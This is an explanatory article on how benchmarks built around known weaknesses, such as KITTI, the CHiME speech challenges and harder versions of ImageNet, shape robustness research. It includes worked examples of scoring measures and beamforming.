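# How benchmarks built around known weaknesses guide research on robustness

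## What a targeted test set is and what it is meant to do

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare systems and track progress. A targeted test set is a benchmark whose makers choose items that they know or suspect current systems fail on, rather than items typical of everyday use. Such tests exist for speech recognition, image recognition, language understanding, machine translation, general exams, coding agents, medicine and chatbot safety. Their makers hope that exposing a failure will draw research towards it, and that the research will make systems more robust. Robustness is how well a system's performance holds up when conditions differ from those of its training or first tests.

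### From the laboratory to the street

KITTI, a driving benchmark from 2012, is old but simple enough to follow from start to finish. One of the tasks it tests is stereo matching, which works out distance using two cameras side by side. The program takes a point in the left picture, looks for the same point in the right picture, and measures how far it has shifted sideways. Near objects shift a lot and distant ones hardly at all. Optical flow is a related problem in which the two pictures come from one camera a moment apart, and the shift gives the motion of each point.

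Before KITTI, researchers mostly compared stereo programs on a laboratory benchmark from Middlebury College. The version then in use had four image pairs, and methods typically got 2–3% of the pixels wrong. Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun (2012) introduced KITTI in *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?* They fitted a station wagon with cameras and a laser scanner and drove it around a mid-size city, through rural areas and along highways. The scanner measured the true distances, which they could use to check a program's answers. The stereo test has 194 image pairs for training and 195 for testing. A program's score is the share of pixels for which its estimated shift between the two images is off by more than three pixels.

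Geiger and colleagues ran ten stereo methods on KITTI. Counting only points that both cameras could see, the best method got 4.72% of the pixels wrong, and the mean was about 14%. Two methods that ranked high on Middlebury did much worse than that mean. Guided cost-volume filtering came eighth with 19.96%, and a graph-cuts method came last with 33.50%. In the slides for their talk, Geiger and colleagues compared guided cost-volume filtering's 2.7% errors on Middlebury with its 46.3% on a KITTI street scene. The comparison is rough, since the street scene is a single picture and the two tests use different image sizes and tolerances. But the tolerances don't explain the gap, because KITTI's was looser, at three pixels against one. Optical flow methods did worse than stereo methods, with the best of nine erring on 11.14% of pixels and the worst on 65.74%. At highway speed a point could move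 as much as 176 pixels between two frames, and none of the methods could handle that.

Middlebury contained little that could reveal this weakness. Its objects were matte, rich in texture, and mostly faced the camera squarely. A patch of patterned cloth is easy to find again in the second picture, so the methods that did best concentrated on tracing the edges of objects accurately. A road has little texture and slopes away from the camera, car bodies reflect, and a bright wall can overload the sensor. In such places a program has to reason from the rest of the scene, and accurate edges matter less. Geiger and colleagues also suspected that researchers had fitted their methods too closely to a handful of pictures.

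The step from Middlebury to KITTI is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system is trained on and the data it is later given. Even a shift that looks small to a person can cause many errors. One experiment in *StereoCarla* (2025), a dataset of simulated driving scenes, varied only the distance between the two cameras in the training images. A network got 4.75% of pixels wrong on KITTI's 2012 images after training with the cameras 54 cm apart, as on the KITTI car, and 91.84% wrong after training with them 10 cm apart. *RobustSpring* (2025), a benchmark that applies 20 kinds of corruption such as blur to test images, found that accurate models were not necessarily robust, and that the same model could withstand one corruption and not another.

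### What the test includes, and for whom it is hard

A representative sample contains items in the proportions in which they occur in the intended use. For driving, it would include many dull stretches of road in ordinary light. KITTI is not representative in this sense, because Geiger and colleagues sorted their recordings into 400 groups by the pattern of distance and motion in the image, and took the image nearest the centre of each group. This makes the proportions more even, so a common layout does not fill the test just because it was recorded often.

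Coverage is a broader notion. It describes how much of the range of situations in the intended use a test includes, and in what proportions. The 2012 stereo and flow images in KITTI, a driving benchmark, contain no moving traffic because the laser scanner rotates as it measures and could provide reliable reference data only where the surroundings stood still. KITTI's makers also excluded tunnels and other badly lit scenes. The 2012 test was therefore easier in these respects than ordinary driving, though it was harder than Middlebury. The survey *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) reports that researchers added 400 scenes with moving vehicles in 2015, after fitting 3D models of cars to the recordings.

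Some researchers object to proportional sampling in principle. In *The HCI Benchmark Suite*, Kondermann, Nair and colleagues call a dataset representative if its results predict performance in the actual application. They doubt that recording ordinary traffic achieves this, because accidents and other rare events seldom appear. They set out instead to include each difficult combination of conditions at least once. They hired about 40 actors, had firefighters empty their tanks onto the road to make puddles, and ran over a puppet with a car. They did all of this on one 300-metre stretch of street, accepting that they could learn little about other places from the data. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger similarly argue that a tester would do better to select the right 100 kilometres than to drive a million.

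The difficulty of a test item is the likelihood that systems of a given ability fail it, so it always depends on the systems. In KITTI's *Stereo Evaluation 2012*, the best method of 2012 had an error of 4.72%. By May 2026, the lowest error in the table was 0.79% on the same pictures of roads. The next four entries had errors of 0.80%, 0.80%, 0.82% and 0.83%, so close that their order is weak evidence of which method is better. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them.

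Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure how close the top scores on a benchmark are. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error, which is roughly the difference that chance alone might produce on a test of that size. If the result is R, their saturation index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and close to 0 when it is large. Nearly half of the 60 language benchmarks they studied showed saturation. They use "stagnation" for cases where the top systems are statistically alike but not near the ceiling. This is also a concern for very hard tests, since a test on which every system scores 3% ranks them no better than one on which every system scores 97%.

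One remedy is to keep changing the test. When Middlebury (2015) replaced its four image pairs with 30, most of them new, its makers weighted each pair in the overall score. They planned to adjust the weights yearly, giving more to difficult scenes and less to those that most methods had solved. They also withheld the answers to the 15 test pairs and allowed each method a single submission, which makes it hard to tune a program to the test. Withholding answers also helps prevent contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. A language model trained on a web page with the answers to an exam may do well on the exam by recall.

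A more direct way to get a hard test is to filter on model failure, keeping only the items that one or more chosen models got wrong. Geiger and colleagues instead chose the streets and took whatever scenes they contained. If they had run guided cost-volume filtering over all their recordings and kept the hundred pictures on which it did worst, the test would have been hard for that method. Its difficulty for any other method would have depended on how much the two methods' faults overlapped.

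### Three claims that can fail separately

The case for a targeted test rests on three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: the test exposes a real weakness, researchers who work on it find methods that fix the weakness, and the fix holds in real use.

A test can be flawed from the start if its reference answers are bad or its conditions rarely arise in use. I think KITTI does fairly well here because its data was recorded on real roads.

 

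Geiger and colleagues removed regions by hand where the laser readings were ambiguous, such as windows and fences, and set the three-pixel tolerance to allow for almost all of the measurement error. Even so, KITTI corrected its reference data in November 2013, and all methods' scores improved slightly. Mistakes in the reference data had therefore caused a small part of the errors measured in 2012.

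The fall in error from 4.72% to 0.79% suggests that the research that followed fixed the weakness. *High-Resolution Stereo Datasets with Subpixel-Accurate Ground Truth* (Scharstein, Hirschmüller and colleagues, 2014), whose authors include a founder of the Middlebury test, credits standard test images and benchmarks with much of the previous decade's progress in stereo vision. But the error in a public table can fall for other reasons. Researchers may have fitted their methods to one car, one set of cameras and one city. Progress elsewhere may also have reduced the error. The leading entry of May 2026, MonSter++, uses models that estimate depth from a single picture, so part of the credit probably belongs to work outside stereo benchmarks.

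Whether a fix holds in real use is the hardest of the claims to check, partly because people mean different things by it.

### Scores, rankings and gains

Three kinds of test result might carry over to deployment. The absolute score carries over if a system that makes errors on 5% of the test also makes errors on about 5% of the inputs it receives in deployment. The ranking carries over if the system that does better on the test also does better in deployment. The gain carries over if a method that reduces errors on the test also reduces them in deployment.

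Work on road scenes offers an example of each, though all of these studies compare one set of recordings with another and none tracks a car in service. Absolute scores can drop sharply on new data. *ROVR-Open-Dataset* (2025) tested depth-estimation models on new driving data, measuring the share of pixels whose estimated distance was close to the true one. Models that scored above 0.98 on KITTI scored below 0.25 on the new data, and models of quite different design fell to about the same level.

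Rankings on one dataset have a mixed record of predicting performance on another. The ranking on Middlebury was a misleading guide to performance on KITTI, at least for the two methods above. For optical flow, however, Bauer, Bruhn and Schmalfuss (2025), in *On the Generalization of Optical Flow*, found that accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on shifted data, though some models did better than the trend. They also found that the ability to generalise had declined in recent years, which suggests that not every gain on a benchmark is a gain in robustness.

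Some gains carry over to data not used in training. *MonSter++* (2025) compares its method, also called MonSter++, with an earlier system, FoundationStereo, on road scenes in four kinds of weather that neither was trained on. The average error was 2.69 for MonSter++ and 4.93 for FoundationStereo.

A system's absolute score on a targeted test should not be expected to match its score in ordinary use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hard conditions make up 5% of driving, and that a system gets 30% of pixels wrong in those conditions and 2% wrong the rest of the time. Its error over all driving is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.4%. On a test made up only of hard conditions, its error is 30%, almost nine times as much.

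The size of a gain on a targeted test, and the ranking it produces, can also mislead. Suppose a new method cuts the error in hard conditions from 30% to 20% but raises it in easy conditions from 2% to 3%. The new method is ten points better on the targeted test, but its error over all driving is 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 3 = 3.85%, up from 3.4%, so the old method would rank first on a representative sample. The new method may still be the safer choice if most crashes happen in the hard conditions.

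## Speech recognition in noisy rooms: the CHiME challenges

Speech recognisers do best when people talk directly into a microphone. When people speak from across a room, the microphone also picks up music, traffic, other voices and echoes from the walls. The CHiME challenges, which began in 2011, are a series of public competitions on this problem. In each round the organisers publish recordings and a baseline system, and research teams try to make fewer errors than the baseline on a common test set. *The CHiME challenges* (Barker, Marxer and colleagues, 2017) explains that the series was meant to fill a gap left by earlier competitions. Most of these used recordings from lecture halls and meeting rooms, which echo but are otherwise quiet, or mixed noise artificially into short clips of speech.

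The usual score is the word error rate. A program lines up the system's transcript with a correct one so that they differ by as few changes as possible. It then counts the words that the system replaced (S), left out (D, for deletions) and added (I, for insertions). If the correct transcript has N words,

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

If someone says "please move the meeting to Friday morning" and the system writes "please move meeting to a Friday warning", it has left out "the", added "a" and replaced "morning" with "warning". Three errors against seven spoken words give a word error rate of 43%. The rate can exceed 100%, because a system can add any number of words that nobody said.

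### Tablets on buses and in cafés

For CHiME-3, in 2015, the organisers fixed six microphones around the edge of a tablet computer. People read *Wall Street Journal* sentences from its screen on buses, in cafés, in pedestrian areas and beside busy streets. *The Third 'CHIME' Speech Separation and Recognition Challenge* (Barker, Marxer and colleagues, 2016) analysed the 26 entries, all of which beat the baseline's word error rate of 33.4%. The best entry, by Yoshioka and colleagues, reached 5.8%, and the runner-up reached 9.1%.

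A weak baseline accounts for much of that fall. After the competition, the organisers rebuilt it with three changes that many teams had made: a simpler way of combining the microphone signals, better adjustment to the speaker and surroundings, and a stronger language model for choosing between likely word sequences. These fairly standard changes cut the baseline's error to 12.8%, closing about 21 of the 28 points between the old baseline and the winner.

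The choice of speakers also mattered a good deal. The test set had 1,320 recordings but only four speakers, and the development set, which teams used for tuning, also had only four speakers. Error rates on the test set were typically double those on the development set. One reason is that the test speakers spoke less intelligibly in noisy places than in a quiet booth, while the development speakers did not.

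CHiME-4, in 2016, used the same recordings but added tracks with only one or two microphones. Vincent, Watanabe and colleagues (2017) explain why in *An analysis of environment, microphone and data simulation mismatches*. They had trained recognisers in some of the four environments and tested them in others, and had also varied the microphones. These changes made little difference to the error, but using fewer microphones increased it considerably. With all six microphones, the CHiME-4 baseline had an error of 11.51% and the best entry had 2.24%. The best entry's error rose to 3.91% with two microphones and 9.15% with one.

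An error of 2.24% doesn't mean the problem of noisy public places was solved, because the speakers all read newspaper sentences aloud, and the training and test recordings came from the same tablet in the same four kinds of place. In their chapter on the series, Barker and colleagues accept that this setup greatly understates the mismatch between training and use in real products.

### Beamforming with masks

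With several microphones, a system can use the fact that a voice reaches each of them at a slightly different time. A beamformer combines their signals so that the voice adds up and the noise partly cancels. The simplest kind, delay-and-sum, shifts the signals until the voice lines up and then averages them. CHiME has a share of the credit for spreading a more selective kind, in which a neural network first estimates where in the signal the speech is. Boeddeker, Erdogan and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Practical Aspects of Neural Mask-Based Beamforming for Far-Field Speech Recognition*, describe the steps:

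1. The program cuts each microphone's signal into short time frames and splits each frame into frequencies, which gives a grid of points.
2. The network estimates for each point how likely it is that speech dominates there, and how likely it is that noise does. These two grids of numbers between 0 and 1 are the masks. The program takes the median of each mask across the microphones.
3. For each frequency, the program uses the masks as weights to compute two matrices, Φ_X for speech and Φ_N for noise. Each matrix records how strong the sound is at each microphone and how closely the signals at each pair of microphones vary together.
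4. From these matrices it computes a weight for each microphone, and adds up the weighted signals.

For the last step, Boeddeker and colleagues mostly use a beamformer called MVDR, for "minimum variance distortionless response". Its weights are

w = Φ_N⁻¹ Φ_X r / trace(Φ_N⁻¹ Φ_X),

where r is a column of zeros with a 1 in the place of a chosen reference microphone, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. Of all the weightings that leave the voice as the reference microphone picked it up, this one lets through the least noise.

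In an invented example, a voice reaches two microphones at the same moment and with the same strength. The noise at the two microphones is unrelated, with power 1 at the first and 3 at the second. The formula gives weights of 3/4 and 1/4, which add up to 1, so the voice passes unchanged. The remaining noise has power (3/4)² × 1 + (1/4)² × 3 = 0.75. A plain average would leave (1/2)² × 1 + (1/2)² × 3 = 1, which is no better than using the first microphone alone.

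The claim that CHiME spread this method needs some qualification. The winner of CHiME-3 used masks with an MVDR beamformer, but computed the masks by clustering rather than with a neural network. The entry that used a neural network for the masks, from Heymann and colleagues at Paderborn University, finished tenth with a word error rate of 12.3%. Its beamformer was closely related to MVDR and maximised the ratio of speech to noise.

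That beamformer was better than its final rank suggests, because the winner had also improved several other parts of the system. Vincent and colleagues report that, with a simple recogniser retrained on the cleaned-up speech, the Paderborn beamformer reduced the error on real test recordings from 33.23% to 14.65%. The group also published its code, *nn gev*, whose listed results include an error of 6.46% on the real test set. A year later the leading CHiME-4 teams were using neural networks to estimate masks.

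Researchers adopted the method soon after it did visibly well on CHiME's shared test, so CHiME plausibly deserves credit for its spread. It's less clear how quickly the method would have spread without the competition, since neural networks were replacing older techniques throughout speech recognition at the time.

### Real noise and simulated noise

The speech in CHiME-1 and CHiME-2 was artificial in one respect: the organisers mixed studio recordings with noise from a family's living room. This let them set the noise level exactly, but it left open whether the results would hold for people actually speaking in noise. CHiME-3 therefore had two matched sets of test recordings, one real and one simulated. Vincent and colleagues compare how several methods did on each, using the development recordings and a simple recogniser:

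| Method | Error on real speech | Error on simulated speech |
|---|---|---|
| No beamforming | 18.70% | 18.71% |
| MVDR aimed in the speaker's direction | 18.20% | 10.78% |
| Delay-and-sum | 12.43% | 14.52% |

MVDR beats delay-and-sum beamforming by almost four points on simulated speech, but it hardly helps on real speech, where delay-and-sum is far better. The results differ because the simulation modelled only the direct path from the speaker's mouth to each microphone. Real surroundings reflect sound, so the voice seems to come from slightly different directions at different frequencies, and a beamformer aimed in a single direction cancels part of it. Mask-based beamformers avoid this problem because they estimate the relations between microphones from the speech itself. Yoshioka and colleagues found that theirs did about equally well on real and simulated recordings.

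Across the 26 entries, scores on simulated speech correlated strongly with scores on real speech, but some entries had very low errors on simulated speech and did proportionally worse on real speech. This made simulated scores a risky basis for choosing between methods, a problem that also arises with artificially altered images. Adding simulated speech to the real training data, however, improved the recogniser in every comparison teams made, and the Paderborn network had learned its masks from simulated speech alone.

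### Dinner parties and guided source separation

For CHiME-5, in 2018, the organisers switched from scripted to unscripted speech. *Guided Source Separation Meets a Strong ASR Backend* (2019) describes recordings of groups of four friends cooking, eating and chatting at home, with two four-microphone Microsoft Kinect devices in each of three rooms. The dataset had about 40 hours for training and five each for development and testing. Two or more people were talking at once in about 40% of the development recordings and 25% of the test recordings.

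CHiME-5 entrants knew when each utterance began and ended. CHiME-6, in 2020, used recordings of the same parties but added a track in which systems had to work out who spoke when, a task called diarization. One team's error rate on the test parties rose from 42.55% with the correct timings to 69.04% when its system had to estimate them. CHiME-6 also corrected some Kinect recordings that had drifted several seconds out of step with each other. However, it introduced a smaller fault by scoring the first minute of each party, which nobody had transcribed, so any words a system recognised there counted as insertions.

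Error rates on the dinner-party recordings have stayed high. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' review of CHiME-7 and CHiME-8, reports that even the best systems have error rates above 30% on the CHiME-6 parties. On the tablet recordings, the error rate fell to 5.8% within one round of the challenge.

Guided source separation came directly out of this work. A group at Paderborn presented it at the CHiME-5 workshop, in a paper about the dinner-party recordings. It uses a beamformer like the one above but gets its masks in a different way:

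1. A diarization system estimates who spoke when.
2. For each utterance, the program takes the signals from all the microphones, along with up to several tens of seconds of sound around it.
3. It fits a statistical model in which each speaker, and the background noise, has a characteristic pattern of differences between the microphones. The diarization guides the fit, because a speaker can account for sound only at times when that speaker may have been talking.
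4. The fitted model gives the probability that each point of the time and frequency grid belongs to the wanted speaker. These probabilities are the mask.
5. An MVDR beamformer uses the mask to extract the speaker's voice, and a recogniser transcribes it.

The method needs no training data because it fits a new model to each utterance. It therefore avoids the mismatch between training and test conditions that can make a neural network less accurate in an unfamiliar room. Its weakness is that it relies on diarization as a first step. If the diarization misses a speaker or detects one who isn't there, the error carries through to the transcript.

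Every team in the main CHiME-7 and CHiME-8 competitions used guided source separation. This is limited evidence that the method works well, because the organisers had built it into their baselines, and one of its inventors is an author of the review. A parallel CHiME-8 competition, on office meetings only, gives a better idea of how much the baseline mattered. Its baseline separated voices with a neural network, and two of its five teams kept that approach. But when Cornell and colleagues ranked the entries from both competitions on the office meetings, the three best systems all used guided source separation. One came from USTC-NERCSLIP, a team in the parallel competition, which had added the method to a baseline that lacked it. The evidence for the method is therefore stronger than its universal adoption in the main competitions would suggest.

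### One system for every room

CHiME-7 (2023) tested systems on three quite different sets of recordings, and CHiME-8 (2024) added a fourth.

| Recordings | Setting | Speakers | Microphones | Length of a session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHiME-6 | Dinner party in a home | 4 | 24, in 6 devices | 2 to 2½ hours |
| DiPCo | Dinner party in one room | 4 | 35, in 5 devices | 20 to 30 minutes |
| Mixer 6 | Interview | 2 | 10 separate devices | about 15 minutes |
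| NOTSOFAR-1 | Office meeting | 4 to 8 | 7, in 1 device | about 6 minutes |

Each team had to enter a single system for all the sets of recordings. The rules barred teams from telling the system how many speakers or microphones there were, or having it detect which set a recording came from and switch methods. The final ranking gave each set equal weight. Cornell and colleagues argue that a test with a narrow, fixed set of conditions rewards methods that fit only those conditions. They add that a general system can almost always be adapted to a particular room later, which is much easier than making a specialised system general.

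The scoring also became stricter. In CHiME-8, a system had to assign each word to the right speaker and place it within about five seconds of the right time. A correct word assigned to the wrong speaker counted as two errors, one missing word and one added word. Error rates from these rounds are therefore not directly comparable with those from CHiME-3 or CHiME-4.

The CHiME-7 results showed that tuning a system to one setting can make it less accurate in others. The team STCON had the lowest error on the CHiME-6 dinner parties, but it had tuned its method of counting speakers too closely to them, and the method found too many people in the two-person interviews. STCON ranked second overall when the correct speaker timings were supplied, but fourth without them on the stricter measure that the review uses.

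The organisers had the same problem with their own software. When they retuned one of the baselines for the short office meetings, it got worse on the other three sets. Its simple method of counting speakers could not suit both a two-hour party with four guests and a six-minute meeting with eight people.

Better methods could handle both. STCON rebuilt its speaker counting for CHiME-8 and won, with fairly even results across all four sets. NTT, a Japanese company, came a close second. Both teams beat a reference system that was given the correct speaker timings and combined guided source separation with Whisper, OpenAI's general-purpose recogniser.

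On the office meetings, these two general systems, STCON and NTT, could be compared with entries to the parallel competition, whose teams knew the setting and microphone layout in advance. One of those specialist teams, USTC-NERCSLIP, came first with an error of about 11%, but STCON and NTT took the next two places, ahead of the other specialists. Being general evidently reduced their accuracy only a little. This is encouraging, but it rests on two teams, since the only other entrant in the general competition was disqualified.

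It's also unclear how well these systems would work in a new room, because every team knew all four sets in advance and could tune on examples from each. Cornell and colleagues consider this the most important limitation, and recommend that future rounds include settings that stay hidden until teams submit. Another limitation is that all the recordings are in English.

CHiME-9, the latest round, introduced new difficulties in two tasks. *A Cocktail-Party Benchmark* (Nguyen, Zmolikova and colleagues, 2025) introduced one, in which several conversations take place at once in the same room and systems receive video as well as sound. Baselines that used only the sound had word error rates above 100%. *BUT System Description for CHiME-9 MCoRec Challenge* (2026) describes an entry that did substantially better than the official baseline. The entry combined different kinds of input and replaced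 a rule-of-thumb clustering step with a language model that uses meaning. *CHiME-9 ECHI* (2026) describes the other task, which is to make conversation clearer for people with impaired hearing.

### Products and real meetings

Little published evidence shows whether gains at CHiME carried over to products in everyday use. The closest evidence is a laboratory test at Microsoft by Boeddeker and colleagues, who warned that the gains might not transfer directly. Sentences in CHiME-3 and CHiME-4 lasted 6.9 seconds on average, longer than most voice queries, and the speakers were less than a metre from the microphones. People talking to a device at home are usually further away and move around more.

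A mask-estimating network trained on CHiME-3's simulated speech was tested on 800 recordings that four people had made in a conference room, using different microphones. The recogniser was trained on 3,400 hours of speech from users of Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant, with added noise and echoes. On a seven-microphone device, the error rate was 17.58% with one microphone, 11.76% with a conventional beamformer designed for that device, and 10.42% with the mask-based beamformer.

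With new hardware and a much stronger recogniser, the mask-based beamformer still outperformed a single microphone, which is good evidence that the method was not merely fitted to CHiME. Its advantage over the conventional beamformer was less certain, because it had processed each recording as a whole, whereas the conventional one could work live. When the mask-based beamformer worked frame by frame, its error rose to 13.08%. A version that processed short segments, with a delay of 0.7 seconds, had an error of 11.29%.

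Most entries to the more recent challenges, CHiME-7 and CHiME-8, combined several recognisers, which improves accuracy but slows processing. NTT also entered a lighter system, which Cornell and colleagues single out as the best compromise between accuracy and efficiency. Without optimisation, it still took 2.46 seconds to process each second of sound.

Even a real gain in accuracy may not matter for every use. Cornell and colleagues had a language model summarise the office meetings from each system's transcripts, then scored the summaries with automatic measures, some of which also relied on language models. Summaries from systems with error rates above 50% scored roughly as well as those from the best system, which had an error rate of about 11%. However, the kind of error mattered, because the summaries became noticeably worse when the researchers randomly deleted half the words from the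 correct transcripts, which also produces an error rate of about 50%. The meetings were short and a professional actor kept each one on topic, so summaries of longer, messier meetings might depend more on accurate transcripts.

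## Image recognition: harder versions of ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare programs for recognising objects. In its standard task, a model assigns a photograph to one of 1,000 classes, such as a breed of dog or a type of boat. The model's accuracy is the share of test photographs for which its first choice is correct. From 2019, several groups published harder test sets that keep ImageNet's classes but change the pictures. Researchers could run hundreds of existing models on these tests without retraining, which makes ImageNet useful for checking whether success on one hard test carries over to another.

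### Computed damage: ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet's test photographs with damage added by software. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) describes 15 kinds of corruption in four groups. Three are noise, such as the grain in a photograph taken in poor light. Four are blurs, four imitate weather and daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital faults such as pixelation and heavy JPEG compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, so every photograph appears in 75 damaged versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on these corruptions because they wanted to know how a model performs on kinds of damage it was not trained on.

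Fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does, so a plain average of error rates would mostly reflect the harsher corruptions. The scoring therefore compares each model with AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. If E₁ to E₅ are a model's error rates at the five severities of one corruption, and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's,

corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅).

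A model's overall score is its mean over all 15 corruptions. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition. A second measure, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each model's error on undamaged photographs, E₀ or A₀, from each of that model's error terms. It measures how much the corruptions raise a model's error, however high that error was to begin with.

Corruption error and relative corruption error can disagree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has error rates of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% in increasing fog, and that AlexNet has 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%. The new model's corruption error is 250/350, or 71%, which looks like a clear improvement. But if the new model gets 25% of clear photographs wrong and AlexNet gets 45% wrong, the new model's relative corruption error is (250 − 125)/(350 − 225), or 100%, because fog raises both models' error rates by the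 same amount at each level.

Hendrycks and Dietterich found much the same pattern in real networks. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, a 2015 network that became a common point of comparison, the error on undamaged photographs fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and the mean corruption error from 100% to 76.7%. The relative measure hardly changed, and if anything got slightly worse. After three years of progress, networks were better at recognising objects but still lost about as much accuracy when the picture was damaged.

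Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average performance over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the world. But the ImageNet-C score weights its 15 corruptions equally, so snow counts as much for a warehouse camera as for one on a ski slope.

### Unaltered photographs: ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet

Three other test sets use unaltered photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues compared them in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020).

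To build ImageNet-A, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues downloaded many labelled photographs from Flickr, the wildlife site iNaturalist and other sources, ran ResNet-50 on them, and kept a selection of those it got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, which is 0.5% because the test has 200 classes. Among more accurate models, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A, so later models closed the gap quickly. Much of the difficulty was evidently specific to ResNet-50 and weaker models. Filtering on model failure can also distort rankings, as it did in language understanding.

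Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built ImageNetV2 by repeating ImageNet's original collection process, to test whether models would do equally well on new photographs rather than to target a known weakness. Accuracy fell by 11–14% across a wide range of models. Engstrom and colleagues later found statistical biases in how the new images were selected and estimated that correcting for them would shrink the drop to 3.6%, which would mean that most of the original drop came from the selection rather than from fragility in the models. However, Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did about equally well on both sets, which suggests that the new photographs were not much harder for humans.

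ObjectNet tests whether a model can recognise an object in an unusual position or place. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues varied each object's rotation, background and camera viewpoint, so that a chair might lie on its side in a bathroom. They reported that performance was 40–45% lower than on other benchmarks. Borji later pointed out possible problems with the labels, but still found a substantial drop after allowing for them. Comparisons with ImageNet use only the 113 classes that the two datasets share.

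### Separating robustness from accuracy

A model may do well on a hard test simply because it is more accurate in general. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on shifted data, and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still more accurate on the shifted data, even though its accuracy dropped by 14 points, compared with five for the first.

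Subtracting one accuracy from the other does not settle which is more robust, because the size of the drop usually depends on where a model starts. Taori and colleagues instead ask what accuracy an ordinary model with the same standard score would have on the shifted data. They call the difference effective robustness, and compute it as follows:

1. Take a set of ordinary models, trained on ImageNet alone with no special method for robustness, and record each one's accuracy on the standard test (x) and on the shifted test (y).
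2. Convert every accuracy p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that a step from 98% to 99% counts for more than a step from 50% to 51%.
3. Fit a straight line through the converted points: logit(y) = a + b × logit(x).
4. For the model under study, put its standard accuracy into this equation and convert the result back to a percentage. Call this expected accuracy β(x).
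5. Effective robustness is the model's actual accuracy on the shifted test minus the expected one: ρ = y − β(x).

Suppose the fitted line has a = −0.5 and b = 1, and that a model scores 80% on the standard test. The logit of 0.8 is ln 4, or 1.386. Subtracting 0.5 gives 0.886, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 70.8% on the shifted test. If the model scores 73% on that test, its effective robustness is 2.2 points. If it scores 70.8%, its effective robustness is zero, even if it outscores weaker models.

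Taori and colleagues list an ImageNet accuracy of 88.3% for EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent, a Google model trained on 300 million extra images. An ordinary model at that level would be expected to lose 8.6 points on ImageNetV2 and score 79.7%. The Google model lost 7.5 points and scored 80.8%, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points. It was the most accurate model in the study, but its ImageNet score predicted almost all of its accuracy on ImageNetV2.

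Effective robustness alone can also mislead, because a method may reduce the drop in accuracy from a shift by making the model worse on both the original and the shifted data. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the model's accuracy on shifted data with the method minus its accuracy on the same data without it. A useful method should score above zero on both measures.

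### 204 models in 213 conditions

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models in 213 conditions, for a total of about a billion predictions. The models included 78 ordinary ones, 86 trained or designed for robustness, and 30 trained on much more data than the standard ImageNet set. Some conditions were synthetic shifts, which altered existing images through the corruptions of ImageNet-C, changes of artistic style, or adversarial attacks (tiny changes calculated to fool a particular model). Seven were natural shifts, which used unaltered images: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and four tests based on video frames.

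For ordinary models, accuracy on ImageNet closely predicted accuracy under natural distribution shifts. A fitted line accounted for nearly all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet. Newer architectures improved accuracy on these tests only about as much as their higher ImageNet accuracy predicted.

Methods that worked against synthetic shifts mostly did not help with natural ones. Four versions of ResNet-50 in the appendix of Taori and colleagues' paper show this. One was trained with four of the corruptions, and another with AugMix and DeepAugment, two methods of distorting training images. AugMix chains together simple operations such as shifting a picture or reducing its colours. DeepAugment passes the picture through a network whose internal numbers have been scrambled.

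| Training of ResNet-50 | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy on corrupted images | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 76.1% | 42.1% | −0.4 points |
| With four of the corruptions | 72.7% | 51.8% | 0.1 points |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.1 points |
| With Instagram images | 81.2% | 54.0% | 1.4 points |

Using DeepAugment and AugMix together raised a model's accuracy on corrupted images by about 16 points, but on ImageNetV2 the model did no better than an ordinary one with the same ImageNet score. When ordinary models were excluded, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks.

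Some corruptions predicted robustness to natural shifts better than others, but training against them did not necessarily produce that robustness. Taori and colleagues describe a model trained on images with altered colour saturation. It lost only 1% of accuracy when the test images were altered in the same way, against 12% for a comparison model. On shifts between video frames, it lost 18%, against 19% for the comparison model.

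Video tests produced partial exceptions. In one kind of test, a model counted as wrong if it misclassified any of about 20 neighbouring frames. On one of these tests, models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the ResNet-50 models among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, because the training had reduced their accuracy so much that models without it still did better.

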